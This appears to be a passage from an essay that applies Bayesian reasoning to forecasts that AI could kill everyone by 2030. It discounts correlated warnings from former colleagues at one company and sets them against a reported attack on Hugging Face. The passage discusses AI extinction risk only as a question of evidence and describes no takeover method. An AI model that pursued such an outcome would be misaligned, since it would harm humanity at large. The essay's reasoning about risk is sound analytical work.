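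The forecast that AI could kill everyone by 2030 has the weakest support. Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and Benton all worked at the same company, and at least three of them specialise in a field with a common set of arguments. Hubinger had also worked at Yudkowsky's institute. If, for illustration, their forecasting errors had a correlation of 0.8, the four would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent sources (4 / (1 + 3 × 0.8)). Adding Chughtai and Engels at the same correlation would leave the total at about 1.2.

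Suppose a reader gives the forecast a 2 percent chance, and each warner is 1.5 times as likely to make it if it is true as if it is false. Four independent warnings would raise her estimate to 9.4 percent. If she counts the four as only 1.2 independent warnings, a crude but reasonable shortcut, her estimate rises to about 3.2 percent. The ideology charge, in its statistical form, therefore lowers her estimate from 9.4 to about 3.2 percent, but not back to 2 percent.

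She could raise her estimate a little because of the attack on Hugging Face, provided she doesn't also count the alarm it caused. The people with good access and weak ties to the community describe problems far less serious than extinction. Hugging Face can describe a break-in, and Robinson can describe a careless company. The high estimates come from people who have close ties to the community or no inside knowledge of the newest systems. One product engineer who had no such ties and could describe a specific internal result would support Coxon's forecast more than several further resignations from safety teams.
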